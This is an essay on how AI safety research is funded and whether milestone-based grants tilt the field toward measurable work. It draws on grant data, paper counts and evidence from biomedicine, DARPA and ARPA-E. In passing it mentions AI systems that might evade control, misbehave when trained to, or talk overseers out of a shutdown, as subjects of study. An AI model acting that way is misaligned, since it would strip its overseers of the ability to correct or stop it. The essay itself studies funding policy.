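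But according to the same review, returns to technical safety research should grow as models become capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about risk and improve their countermeasures. A funder who accepts this feedback argument will prefer testable work because testing improves it, and will make much the same grants as a funder who simply likes to see results.

Some critics also thought the benchmark money hardly counted as safety money. Part of it went to academics who build AI agents, and a better benchmark may help them build more capable ones. A foundation staff member had told applicants in advance that most of the effort should go into measuring agents rather than improving them.

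The next call steered applicants by topic even more openly. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, including jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, and warned of a high bar for others. The foundation planned to spend at least $40 million through this call, and applicants could see its preferences before they wrote any milestones.

### Larger grants in 2025 and 2026

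By September 2026, the 2024 figures were out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists the foundation's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2024 figure is higher than $50 million because it covers more than research projects. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

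It doesn't divide these totals by research area, but it does describe four large grants:

- $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far.
- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade control.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is expanding its benchmarking.
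- An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Everything in the table above totals about $116 million over three years, and the Resolution grant alone is larger. It shows that the largest funder in the field will pay for theory. It is harder to tell whether the share of funding going to theory has risen, because the grant is at most 16% of the expected 2026 total, part of it will pay for experiments and computing power, and a foundation naturally picks grants it is proud of for an announcement like this.

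Coefficient Giving explains the growth by saying that its leaders now expect powerful AI sooner, want the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors, and have cut the number of people who must approve a grant. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. The foundation doesn't mention relaxing any milestone rule. From the outside, it appears to have begun funding theory on a large scale because its staff changed their minds about what was urgent.

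A change of mind at Coefficient Giving has unusually large effects. In one public tally of AI safety funders, it accounts for more than 70% of the roughly $550 million given in 2025, although the tally includes policy work and may count some money twice. With one funder this dominant, readers can easily mistake a few people's opinions about research for a structural feature of the field.

### Papers and people

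Grants fund only part of AI safety research, because many safety researchers work for companies or hold ordinary university posts. One group used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
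| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 | 25% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |

Agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason, is the closest category to conceptual research, and it contains very few of the papers. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are nearly as rare, although evaluations dominated Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024. The largest subject is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which often has no agreed measure of success. The papers are therefore weighted towards experiments on real models, but many of those experiments are not especially easy to score.

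The group also searched the papers for safety organisations and funders, and found a link to at least one in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers it could retrieve. In 2026, it found links in 150 of 954. Even allowing for missed links, most of these researchers apparently chose their subjects without money from a specialist safety funder, so those funders' milestones can't explain much of the mix of subjects.

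Conferences give a distorted view of the field. Their reviewers are used to experiments, and much conceptual work, along with some well-funded practical work, appears on forums or in reports that are never submitted to them. For example, the count includes only nine papers on AI control, the subject for which Redwood is best known.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found few or no company papers on safety by design, multi-agent safety, or model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. They didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study these subjects. Safety by design sounds like the sort of theory that milestones might discourage, but experiments on model organisms can be quite easy to score. The companies were therefore passing over some scorable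 work too, with no outside funder setting them milestones.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed source on the number of people in the field, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025. Its entries add up to 100 people at organisations classed under evaluations and 12 at active organisations classed under agent foundations or theoretical safety. The 12 exclude another ten at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the list shows as having ended its research in 2024 and moved into advocacy.

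The ratio of eight to one depends on giving every organisation a single label. All 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute count as evaluators, for example, although the institute had an alignment team. The staff numbers are the author's intuitive guesses, based on websites, LinkedIn and published work. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and one suggested that the whole field might be 50–100% larger than the estimate. Even so, theory was a small part of the field in 2025 unless the estimates are very wrong. If Resolution reaches the 40 to 80 staff it wants, it alone will employ several times as many people as the theory groups on that list, though not all of them will be theorists.

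### What experts say they would fund

Funders might be right to favour evaluations. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, then multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and 53 people responded.

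In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, nine of the 15 areas ranked most promising involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, as did the five areas on which respondents agreed most. Traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that dangerous-capability evaluations were still underfunded, although critics thought this kind of work received too much money.

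This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the survey defined tractability. Respondents rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements", so anyone who thought a grant would produce important but unmeasurable progress had to rate the area lower. One of the survey's two questions therefore already favored measurable work, which is the preference in dispute.

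Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem on which Wentworth's Alice gave up, shows how much this matters.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |

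Respondents rated it more important than two of the top 15 areas, but its low tractability score kept it well outside that group. They may have thought that $10 million would achieve little there, or that nobody could measure what it achieved. The survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and only the second would point to streetlight bias.

However, the definition lowered scores for security work more than for conceptual work. The widest gap between importance and tractability was for access control and interface hardening (4.75 against 2.75), and most of the other wide gaps were also in security. This is engineering work, and it scores low on tractability because it is slow and expensive. The theory at the bottom of the ranking was mostly about why deep learning works. Respondents may doubt that such theory would prevent a catastrophe yet have no view on whether someone should define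 correctability.

Very few people rated each area. The top area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, was rated by three people, who all gave it the maximum 5 for importance. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people rated them. Respondents rated the areas they knew, so some were probably promoting their own field. A future survey could cheaply test the effect of the wording by leaving "measurable" out of the question for half the respondents.

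### How many people work on alignment?

The dispute about headcount in June 2026 was partly a dispute about words. In *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett listed the people they knew of who were directly working out how to align superintelligent AI. The list was short:

- the Alignment Research Center;
- probably Resolution, which had launched the day before;
- parts of Google DeepMind;
- scattered academics and independent researchers.

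Nguyen and Barnett wrote that most of the remaining safety researchers do indirect work, such as evaluations, risk assessment, control and policy. They weren't necessarily calling this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

Paul Christiano's count of a few hundred is based on a wider definition that includes incremental work on existing systems. He accepts a distinction between improving alignment and merely detecting its absence, but finds it odd to say that people who study misalignment aren't "working on alignment". If asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building model organisms.

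| Who counts | Rough number |
|---|---|
| People directly seeking methods for superintelligent AI | A short list of groups |
| People directly improving alignment, including by small steps | A few hundred |
| Everyone in technical AI safety | About 600 in 2025, possibly many more |

All three rows can be true at once. Other participants showed how hard it is to draw the first line. One objected that Nguyen and Barnett had included DeepMind's work on debate, which won't work at every level of capability, but left out similar practical research elsewhere. Another distinguished methods that would work for any AI from methods for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. Aligning those first systems may be far easier, and much more of today's research is relevant to it. Readers also named several small groups missing from the list.

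Estimates of safety's share of the broader literature also depend on how safety is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, or about one in eight. In the conference count, which excludes subjects such as fairness and general reliability, about one paper in 24 concerns safety. A critic and a defender could each cite the count that supports their case, although the two counts also cover different institutions.

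The important disagreement for a funder is whether small improvements will carry over to superintelligent systems, and a more careful count of the people working on AI safety won't narrow it. Someone who thinks they will carry over can see those few hundred people as a small but sensible field, while someone who doesn't will think only a few dozen of them are working on the real problem.

### Paying people to decide what is needed

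Hardly anyone is paid to work out which AI safety research is most needed. A 2026 LessWrong post calls this task the alignment meta-problem. It involves predicting how developers will build and deploy dangerous AI, then identifying the problems that would have to be solved along the way. Researchers do this in their spare time or while writing grant applications, and staff at foundations and AI companies do it internally and publish little. The post came out of a conversation with a donor who might have given more to alignment if they could tell what would be useful.

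Its author guessed that about 0.1% of alignment funding goes to this kind of work. The same fraction of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would be $1 million. Spending ten times as much would pay for itself if it made the rest of the budget 1% more valuable. That is a small improvement, but nobody has shown that such work would achieve it, and the author has a stake in the answer because much of their own research is of this kind.

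One alignment researcher said that "going meta" is one of the most common ways to drift away from the hard parts of the problem. He thought it feels easier because vague ideas about strategy are less likely to be proved wrong. He would pay people who already understand the hard parts to explain them, but not people who have just finished a training programme. Another researcher said the clearest signal comes from trying an idea and seeing where it fails.

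The first objection is more a reason to be selective about who gets the money than a reason not to spend it. The larger practical obstacle is that prioritisation work has no measure of success either. Funders who avoid work they can't measure will tend to avoid this too, so they will be slow to learn that they have been funding the wrong things.

### Four explanations for the tilt

AI safety could have ended up with many experimenters and few theorists for several reasons. Each would produce a different pattern, and funders must already have some of the data needed to tell them apart.

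| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| There are few qualified theorists | Money offered for theory goes unspent or to weak teams | Hiring and rejection records at funders that sought theory |
| Funders believe other work is more valuable | Spending changes when staff or their opinions change, under the same rules | Dated internal rankings of research areas |
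| Language models made experiments more attractive | Researchers who need no safety grant make the same shift | Changes of topic among company staff and tenured academics |
| Milestone rules filter out conceptual work | Conceptual work does worse where the rules are stricter | Applications, awards and renewals by type of work, with the terms of each grant |

The success of language models is probably the main explanation. One participant in the *PSA* discussion said people used to assume that building a human-level AI would require a theory of intelligence, which might also show how to steer it. Then companies made a lot of progress with data, computing power and trial and error, and it became harder to see what role abstract theory had. Another participant added that small practical steps naturally look better as AI improves, because current problems come to resemble the ones people had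 always worried about. The timing fits, since the conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 370 in 2024, most of them apparently without money from a specialist safety funder.

That can't explain why one foundation put half of its 2024 research money into agent benchmarks when it could have funded, say, more interpretability. The foundation's beliefs explain that choice better. Open Philanthropy says that it spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because it was disappointed by its earlier grants, and that it was slow to notice how AI progress was changing the likely returns.

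The other reason it gives is a shortage of people, specifically grantmakers. It had searched for a senior outsider with long experience of technical safety to run the programme, but failed to find one. Coefficient Giving still calls staff time its main constraint. Having too few expert grantmakers would slow every kind of grant, but probably conceptual ones most, because a generalist can more easily see what a benchmark is for than judge a definition of correctability. Resolution has the money to pay far more than universities do, so its attempts to fill its posts should make it clearer whether theorists are scarce too.

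Of the possible causes of the overall tilt, milestone rules have the least evidence. The Alignment Project tied its payments to milestones and still funded mathematicians and economists, while Open Philanthropy's tilt in 2024 came from its choice of topic. But two funders are a poor sample, and their grants wouldn't show whether some researchers never applied because the application form asked for deliverables.

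A funder could check its own records for streetlight bias. Suppose conceptual projects make up 20% of applications, 18% of awards and 8% of renewals. Most of the losses then come at renewal, and the milestone checks may be the cause. If the shares are 20%, 6% and 6%, the problem is in the selection panel, and if they are 5% throughout, the funder has to look at who applies and why. None of these patterns would show whether the lost projects were any good. To find out, the funder could randomly split expert assessors into two groups, give both the same proposals but remove the milestones from one group's copies, and ask each group to rank the proposals by value. If conceptual projects ranked clearly higher without the milestones, the milestones would be affecting which problems get funded.

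## What milestones and long-term funding did in other sciences

No AI safety funder has published a test like that. Other fields have better evidence. Economists have compared long and short grants in biomedicine and pay schemes in the laboratory, and DARPA has spent decades measuring computer scientists' work. People generally explore less when money depends on an early test. It is much less clear how much this harms research, and in one famous case frequent testing rescued a field.

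### Longer grants in biomedicine

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known study of grant rules, compared two groups of accomplished biomedical scientists in the United States. One group held five-year appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets scientists change direction, is lenient at the first renewal, and gives those who lose the appointment money to wind down gradually. The other group relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grant runs for three to five years and pays for a project the applicant specified in advance. If the NIH turns down a renewal, the money stops without a wind-down period.

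The institute picks scientists who are already doing well, which complicates such a comparison. So the economists used a control group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the 73 Hughes investigators, who had joined between 1993 and 1995. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

By the study's preferred estimate, appointment as a Hughes investigator led a scientist to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics, judging by the keywords of their papers. They published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

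Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that the investigators were pursuing riskier projects. The percentages support that reading only loosely. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, then flops stayed at about the same share of the total, while the share of top papers grew by about 40% (1.96 / 1.39). Greater risk-taking alone should have raised the share of flops too. But a failed project often produces no paper, so citations can't show how many of the investigators' projects failed.

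The larger difficulty is that a Hughes appointment brings more money, prestige and expert feedback as well as time and freedom, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The institute may also have noticed promise that an applicant's publication record didn't yet show. NIH grantees have to say what they will do, but they are lightly supervised compared with DARPA contractors, so the study doesn't directly test milestones, and the effect of real go/no-go gates could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. Everyone in the sample had also already won a major award, so the study doesn't show what five free years would do for a newcomer like Wentworth's Alice.

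Short funding cycles also take up more of researchers' time. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single proposal takes about 25 to 50 days to write. With success rates of 10% to 25%, that is 100 to 500 days of work for each funded project. If grants last one year instead of five, and renewal takes as much work as a new application, researchers do this work five times as often. Most of these figures come from researchers' own reports of their time, so they may well be too high. A milestone review within a longer grant should also take less work than a new application.

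### A lemonade stand with a go/no-go gate

A laboratory experiment can change the payment rule and nothing else, which the Hughes study couldn't do. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, players chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use, with more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else.

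The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school. To find it, a player had to abandon a decent recipe and change several things at once, probably losing money for a while. Improving the old recipe was safer but gained little.

| Pay scheme | Players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% |
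| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if early profits are too low | 45% |
| The same gate, with compensation if the game ends | 65% |

The third scheme, which Ederer and Manso call the exploration contract, did best. Players could fail for ten periods at no cost, but they had a strong reason to learn from their failures. They tried a location other than the default in 80% of those periods, compared with 50% for players who earned a share of all profits.

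The fourth row is the closest this literature comes to a clean test of a go/no-go gate. These players had the same contract as those in the row above, plus one rule about early profits. That rule removed almost all of the contract's advantage over ordinary pay for performance. Paying players whose game ended early restored more than half of what was lost, which gives some support to the idea of giving stuck researchers a few months' salary to leave.

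In the multitask model, distortion arises because nobody measures some of the valuable work. The experiment had no such work, since only profit mattered and the experimenters measured it perfectly. The gate was harmful because it came too early.

The first row is less favorable to critics of milestones. People on a fixed wage explored a lot but unsystematically. Only 55% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried and earned, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. A funder who drops every test may get a lot of exploration that produces little learning.

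The lemonade-stand experiment was small, with only about 50 players in each of the three main groups. The gap between 80% and 40% is far too large to be luck, but the gap between 80% and 60% is only about two standard errors. Sessions lasted an hour and paid $24 on average. A second experiment, about prospecting for gold, gave similar results. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions has registered *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which repeats the lemonade task. The registry entry gives an end date of April 2026 but lists the study as ongoing.

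A bigger limitation is that the experimenters had put the best location for selling lemonade outside the business district. If the business district had been the best location, the exploration contract would have paid people to waste ten periods. So a funder can learn from the experiment how to get more exploration, but not whether a particular field needs it.

### How one decent result can end a search

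Early results can narrow a search even when no funder reacts to them. Hoelzemann and colleagues, whose genetics study was an earlier example of streetlight bias, also built a model of how this happens. In the model, several researchers choose among projects whose value may be low, medium or high. After the first period, they all see what the others found and choose again. A researcher who explores a bad project bears the loss alone, but anyone can use a good discovery.

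In their numerical example there are five researchers and five projects. A project is worth 0 with a probability of 70%, 6 with a probability of 10%, and 15 with a probability of 20%. Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who works on it in both periods gets 12. If she alone tries an unknown project, she expects 3.6 in the first period. In the second she has a 20% chance of 15 and otherwise falls back on the 6:

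> 3.6 + (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6) = 3.6 + 7.8 = 11.4

That is less than 12, so she stays with the known project. The others make the same calculation, so nobody looks for a project worth 15.

If the five had known nothing about the projects, each would have tried a different one, and then all would have moved to the best. Each would expect 3.6 in the first period and about 11 in the second, or 14.6 in total, so the information left each of them worse off even though it was true and useful.

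The lone explorer would have given up 0.6 of her own expected payoff, but her search would have been worth 1.8 to each of the other four. This is a good argument for having funders. A funder who cares about the total payoff can compensate the explorer for the 0.6 she gives up, but can also discourage exploration by rewarding everyone for results on the known project.

However, the effect needs fairly particular conditions. With the other numbers unchanged, it occurs only when the known project is worth between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range, people explore anyway, and above it, the group does better by staying with the known project. The effect also doesn't occur in a field where breakthroughs are extremely rare, because searching for them isn't worthwhile.

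To see whether people behave like this, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online game in December 2024 in which groups of five looked for gems hidden in mountains. When the players started with no information, they found a diamond in every round that had one. When they started out knowing the location of a ruby, a medium prize, they found the diamond in only 46% of those rounds. Group earnings fell by only about 5%, because a ruby is still worth having, so a funder who tracked average returns would hardly have noticed the drop in discoveries.

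The effect weakened when players competed for payouts. When a mountain paid at most three players, knowing about the ruby no longer reduced earnings, though it probably still reduced discoveries. The effect disappeared when a mountain paid only the first player to choose it.

Their genetic data include a real example of this pattern. In 1982, researchers linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a gene that looked moderately promising. Researchers focused on that gene, and the real cause was not known until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, had only weak early leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, eight years before the cause of Tangier disease was known, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

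The size of the effect across thousands of diseases is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The abstract of the June 2025 revision gives a loss of 16 percentage points, but the main table gives about 11. The introduction gives an average delay of 2.8 years, but the table gives 1.7. The estimate that uses mouse genes to isolate cause is 60 points, but it isn't comparable with the others because its reference group includes diseases for which scientists had already made the breakthrough. The effect of competition is also uncertain. The estimated effect in crowded fields was close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in quiet fields.

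In AI safety, a benchmark on which current methods do fairly well could be the equivalent of the ruby, though the link to milestones is still only an analogy.

### Active management at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, doesn't obviously fit the idea that gates discourage exploration and leave agencies with cautious projects. According to ExecutiveGov, its staff review every project's milestones and work plan each quarter. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) counts active project management among the agency's defining features, and the Academies note that programme directors have the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fall short. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* adds that managers can do this quickly and at their own discretion.

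Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal records to study how managers use this power. They treated each decision like a financial option: after paying for a first stage, the manager may abandon, shrink or expand the project. Managers changed projects often, deadlines most of all, and reacted more strongly to bad performance than to good.

So ARPA-E's milestones are less strict than the word "gate" suggests, since a team that misses a target may get a new date. This fits Jackel's description of DARPA. It also means the lemonade result applies less strongly to ARPA-E, because the rule there was fixed and the players knew it. A researcher who expects her manager to listen to a good explanation has less reason to play safe.

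Projects whose schedule or budget managers cut produced fewer short-term outputs than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut, which may mean the managers chose the right ones. Comparing projects of similar final size is sensible, since a smaller project should produce less anyway. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research more productive when the agency also accepts high risk at the start. But a manager who judges by early output will tend to cut projects with little of it, so those projects will look weak by the same standard, and we can't know what they would have discovered later without the cuts.

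The agency does seem to tolerate risk when it first chooses projects. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tended to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, and appeared to prefer those that reviewers called "creative". These choices brought no significant loss in short-term performance. An agency that uses milestones can evidently still fund unusual projects if one person has the discretion to pick them.

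Milestones are easier to use in energy technology because properties such as a battery's capacity can be measured objectively. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits only mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies that still have much room to improve, in areas the existing innovation system serves badly. Interpretability might qualify, but work on defining correctability has no performance curve yet.

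### Panels that mark down risky work

European evidence suggests that much of the narrowing happens before any milestone applies. In 2022, Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues studied the European Research Council, using novelty as a proxy for risk. The council is a useful case because it was set up to fund ambitious research and its grants last up to five years.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises the finding that applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win funding than other applicants. The penalty applied to early-career researchers and even to scientists with highly cited papers. Schweiger and colleagues add that most of the bias arose in the first round, when panel members saw only a short project description and a CV. They also call for more studies to confirm and explain the bias.

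That timing matters because first-round panels don't check milestones, and applicants who fail there never reach a gate. Müller's point about hurried reviewers fits the pattern better than any rule about deliverables does. Some other reviews of grant decisions found a similar pattern. In a Swiss programme, for example, scientists with more novel work got lower ratings and were less likely to win an award.

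In Japan, papers funded by competitive grants were more novel on average than papers funded by money that institutions distributed internally, but this held only for high-status researchers. Among junior and lower-status researchers, competitive funding was associated with less novelty. These comparisons can't establish cause, because different people apply for different kinds of funding. If the effect is real, competition may free researchers with established reputations while making everyone else more careful.

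The European study also found that early-career scientists who won a grant became more likely to do risky work than those who applied and failed, while senior winners didn't change. Long grants with fairly few restrictions may therefore have the most effect on researchers who haven't settled into a subject, which is rather encouraging for a young field like AI safety. Howard Hughes takes almost the opposite approach, choosing people with long records.

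These measures of novelty are crude. A common method scores a paper by how unusual the pairings of journals in its reference list are. A paper that cites a botany journal alongside a physics journal will score as novel whether or not its idea is good. Conceptual work posted on forums would get no score.

### How measurement revived speech recognition

In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter attacking speech recognition research. He thought the field attracted money for the same reasons as schemes to turn water into petrol, and that its practitioners behaved like inventors rather than scientists, building systems and announcing success without learning anything the next group could use. Pierce was influential. Three years earlier he had chaired a committee whose report ended most American funding for machine translation, and Bell Labs largely stopped its own work on speech recognition.

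DARPA tried again with a programme from 1971 to 1976 that had a firm target: a system had to understand sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with less than 10% error. One system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, met the target, but this didn't protect the field, and DARPA ended the programme. Harpy's score was hard to interpret because teams had worked on different tasks with different sentences.

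According to Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, a DARPA manager called Charles Wayne wanted to fund speech research again in the mid-1980s and needed a programme that could survive criticism like Pierce's. So he gave every team the same task and the same training recordings. At set intervals, a neutral government body, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the teams on recordings they hadn't seen.

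The score was usually the word error rate:

> word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and the machine gets six wrong, misses two and adds two, the word error rate is 10%. The measure is blunt because missing "the" counts as much as missing "not", but other people can check the rate themselves instead of trusting the team that reports it.

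By Liberman's account, many researchers hated being told exactly what to do and then tested on it repeatedly, which made them feel like small children. Sceptics argued that you can't turn water into petrol however carefully you measure. But error rates fell year after year, and sponsors could see the progress and kept paying. The scoring program was available to everyone, so people who had complained about two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Because all the teams used the same data, they could also tell which of a rival's ideas had worked and copy them. Some groups joined the evaluations without any DARPA money.

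This is the best historical case for measurable milestones, and it supports two of the arguments for them: the tests gave an outside funder grounds for trust, and they gave researchers fast feedback. Unfunded groups also volunteered, which suggests that the feedback was valuable even with no grant at stake. The earlier programme had a target too but didn't achieve the same thing, and the difference was that Wayne made results comparable.

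Speech recognition also had a big advantage over conceptual research, because people can listen to a recording and agree on what the speaker said. Wayne only had to make everyone measure success in the same way, without first having to settle what it was.

### What the tests shut out

Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who lived through this period, is grateful to Wayne and has written that no other kind of programme could have got American funding at the time. But in 2011 he complained that the field had moved too far toward statistical methods. Their success had crowded out nearly everything else, and students no longer learned linguistics, or even the old objections to the methods they were using.

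One of those objections was that models predicting each word from the few words before it can't handle grammatical links across a long sentence. Early researchers knew the models' limits but accepted them for practical reasons. Church worried that their students would take the models for granted and not know what to do when the easy gains ran out.

Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan had described the mechanism in 1996, in an article that argued, only half in jest, for increasing error rates. A new idea will usually do worse at first than a mature system that has been tuned for years. When researchers compare scores every few months, that is enough to make them drop the new idea. They make much the same choice as the lemonade players who stayed in the business district.

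Their own work is a good test of the complaint. They had been combining neural networks with the standard statistical systems since around 1990, but this remained a minority approach for years. Around 2011, researchers using much larger networks cut error rates on a standard test of telephone conversations by about a third, and within a few years neural networks had become the dominant approach.

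The delay may have had little to do with funding, since the large networks needed computing power and data that nobody had in 1996, though one can argue that the evaluations held back the new approach by rewarding small improvements to the older method. Once the new approach worked, the shared tests made the result hard to dismiss. Church expected that progress would soon require richer linguistics, and this mostly didn't come true. But he was right that the field had become narrow, and the method that replaced the favoured one came from outside the mainstream.

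### Why universities left DARPA's programmes

The second example from DARPA's history is evidence against frequent go/no-go decisions. In the early 2000s, under director Tony Tether, the agency made more use of these decisions, often after 12 to 18 months. The main professional societies in computer science complained in a joint submission to a May 2005 hearing on the state of the field, held by the science committee of the House of Representatives. They said that the short cycles, together with more secrecy and limits on who could take part, were driving universities out of DARPA's work and leaving nobody to pay for long-term research.

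The figures they relied on came from DARPA.

| Fiscal year | DARPA spending on computer science | Part that went to universities | University share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $546m | $214m | 39% |
| 2004 | $583m | $123m | 21% |

The total had risen slightly while the universities' part fell by 43%.

A milestone gate would trouble a professor in particular. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, and a gate at 18 months can end the funding less than a third of the way through. The professor then has to find a new grant for the student or ask her to change her thesis, whereas a company can move an engineer to another contract. A careful professor may therefore not apply.

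DARPA disputed the explanation and attributed the fall to changes in particular programmes: supercomputing had moved from research to building machines, much of the agency's work on information security had become classified, Congress had shut down a controversial data-mining programme, and some research on intelligent software was ready to be integrated into larger systems. None of these reasons involves a gate. Tether also argued that DARPA existed to turn discoveries into military capability and had no duty to support any one discipline, and that computer scientists were working in many programmes that weren't labelled computer science.

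Both sides could be right. If DARPA moved money towards building things, that shift would have led it to use more gates and hire fewer professors, so the gates needn't have caused the drop in hiring. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how many university groups turned down or never sought money because of the review schedule. The societies had plenty of testimony about this but no count. Regina Dugan, who took over the agency in 2009, made repairing its relations with universities an early priority, which suggests she thought the damage was real.

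Universities were still willing to take on hard tests. In October 2005, a few months after the hearing, a Stanford team won DARPA's Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles over 132 miles of desert. The goal was very easy to measure, since the $2 million prize went to the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. But the students' salaries did not depend on passing a review at month 18, so a team could spend a year on an approach that looked hopeless, as long as the vehicle worked on race day.

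Speech researchers took tests far more often than this and prospered, so frequent testing can't be the whole problem. A speech team that scored badly in the spring learned why and could try again in the autumn. The professors were complaining about a test that could end the work before it was ready to be tested.

### How far this carries over to AI safety

All this research depends on fields that had already agreed on what success was, even if their measures of it could mislead in detail. Azoulay and colleagues could count citations because biologists more or less recognise a good paper eventually. The lemonade stand had profits, and the genetic database had a score for how strongly a gene is linked to a disease. ARPA-E's projects produced papers and patents, which are plentiful but poor measures of value.

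The comparison is close enough for much AI safety work. A team trying a new way to make models resistant to jailbreaks resembles the lemonade player who leaves the business district. The team's scores will probably get worse before they get better. The studies suggest that its funder should let it report those scores without consequences for a year or more. They also suggest judging the team on the final result and paying it something if the project has to close, but not giving up the jailbreak test.

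Correctability is a harder case because even the generous schemes in these studies ended with an evaluation. The exploration contract paid players nothing for early profits but half of the later ones, and Howard Hughes reviewers waited five years before reviewing the work. Players on a fixed wage, whose pay never depended on their results, did worse than those on the exploration contract. Five years instead of one would give a correctability team more time to find the right answer, but its funder would still need some way to recognise it. The Tangier researchers lost 17 years pursuing the wrong gene, but when someone found the right one, the others could check it.

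## Whether conceptual progress can be judged without a score

The Tangier researchers could check their answer because they already agreed on what it means for a gene to cause a disease. A funder who exempts correctability research from milestones can't rely on that kind of agreement, so the exemption is defensible only if someone can still tell good work from bad.

### Three kinds of check

People check research in three ways, which demand different things of whoever is checking.

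- They can measure an outcome, such as a jailbreak failure rate. A funder can read the number without understanding how the team achieved it.
- They can verify an argument, such as a proof or a counterexample. This takes skill, but skilled people who go through the steps nearly always agree in the end, even if some of them think the work is pointless.
- They can rely on expert judgement alone. An experienced person reads the work and says whether it matters. If another expert disagrees, they have no procedure for settling it.

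One project can need proof, measurement and judgement. Suppose a team proves that an AI system with a certain property will never resist shutdown. Mathematicians can verify the proof, and engineers can measure whether a real system with that property still does useful work. People still have to judge whether the theorem should also have covered systems that talk their overseers out of a shutdown, because proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem addresses the right problem.

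Scorable work also requires judgement, since somebody has to decide that 500 particular jailbreak prompts are worth resisting. But they make that judgement at the start, and the funder can then read the score for the rest of the grant. In conceptual research, the team may have to revise that judgement every month.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The best-documented attempt to judge conceptual safety research took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI worked outside academia, mainly on agent foundations, and few people had the background to assess its work. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI submitted its most noteworthy recent results: four papers, one still a draft, and a result it had not yet written up.

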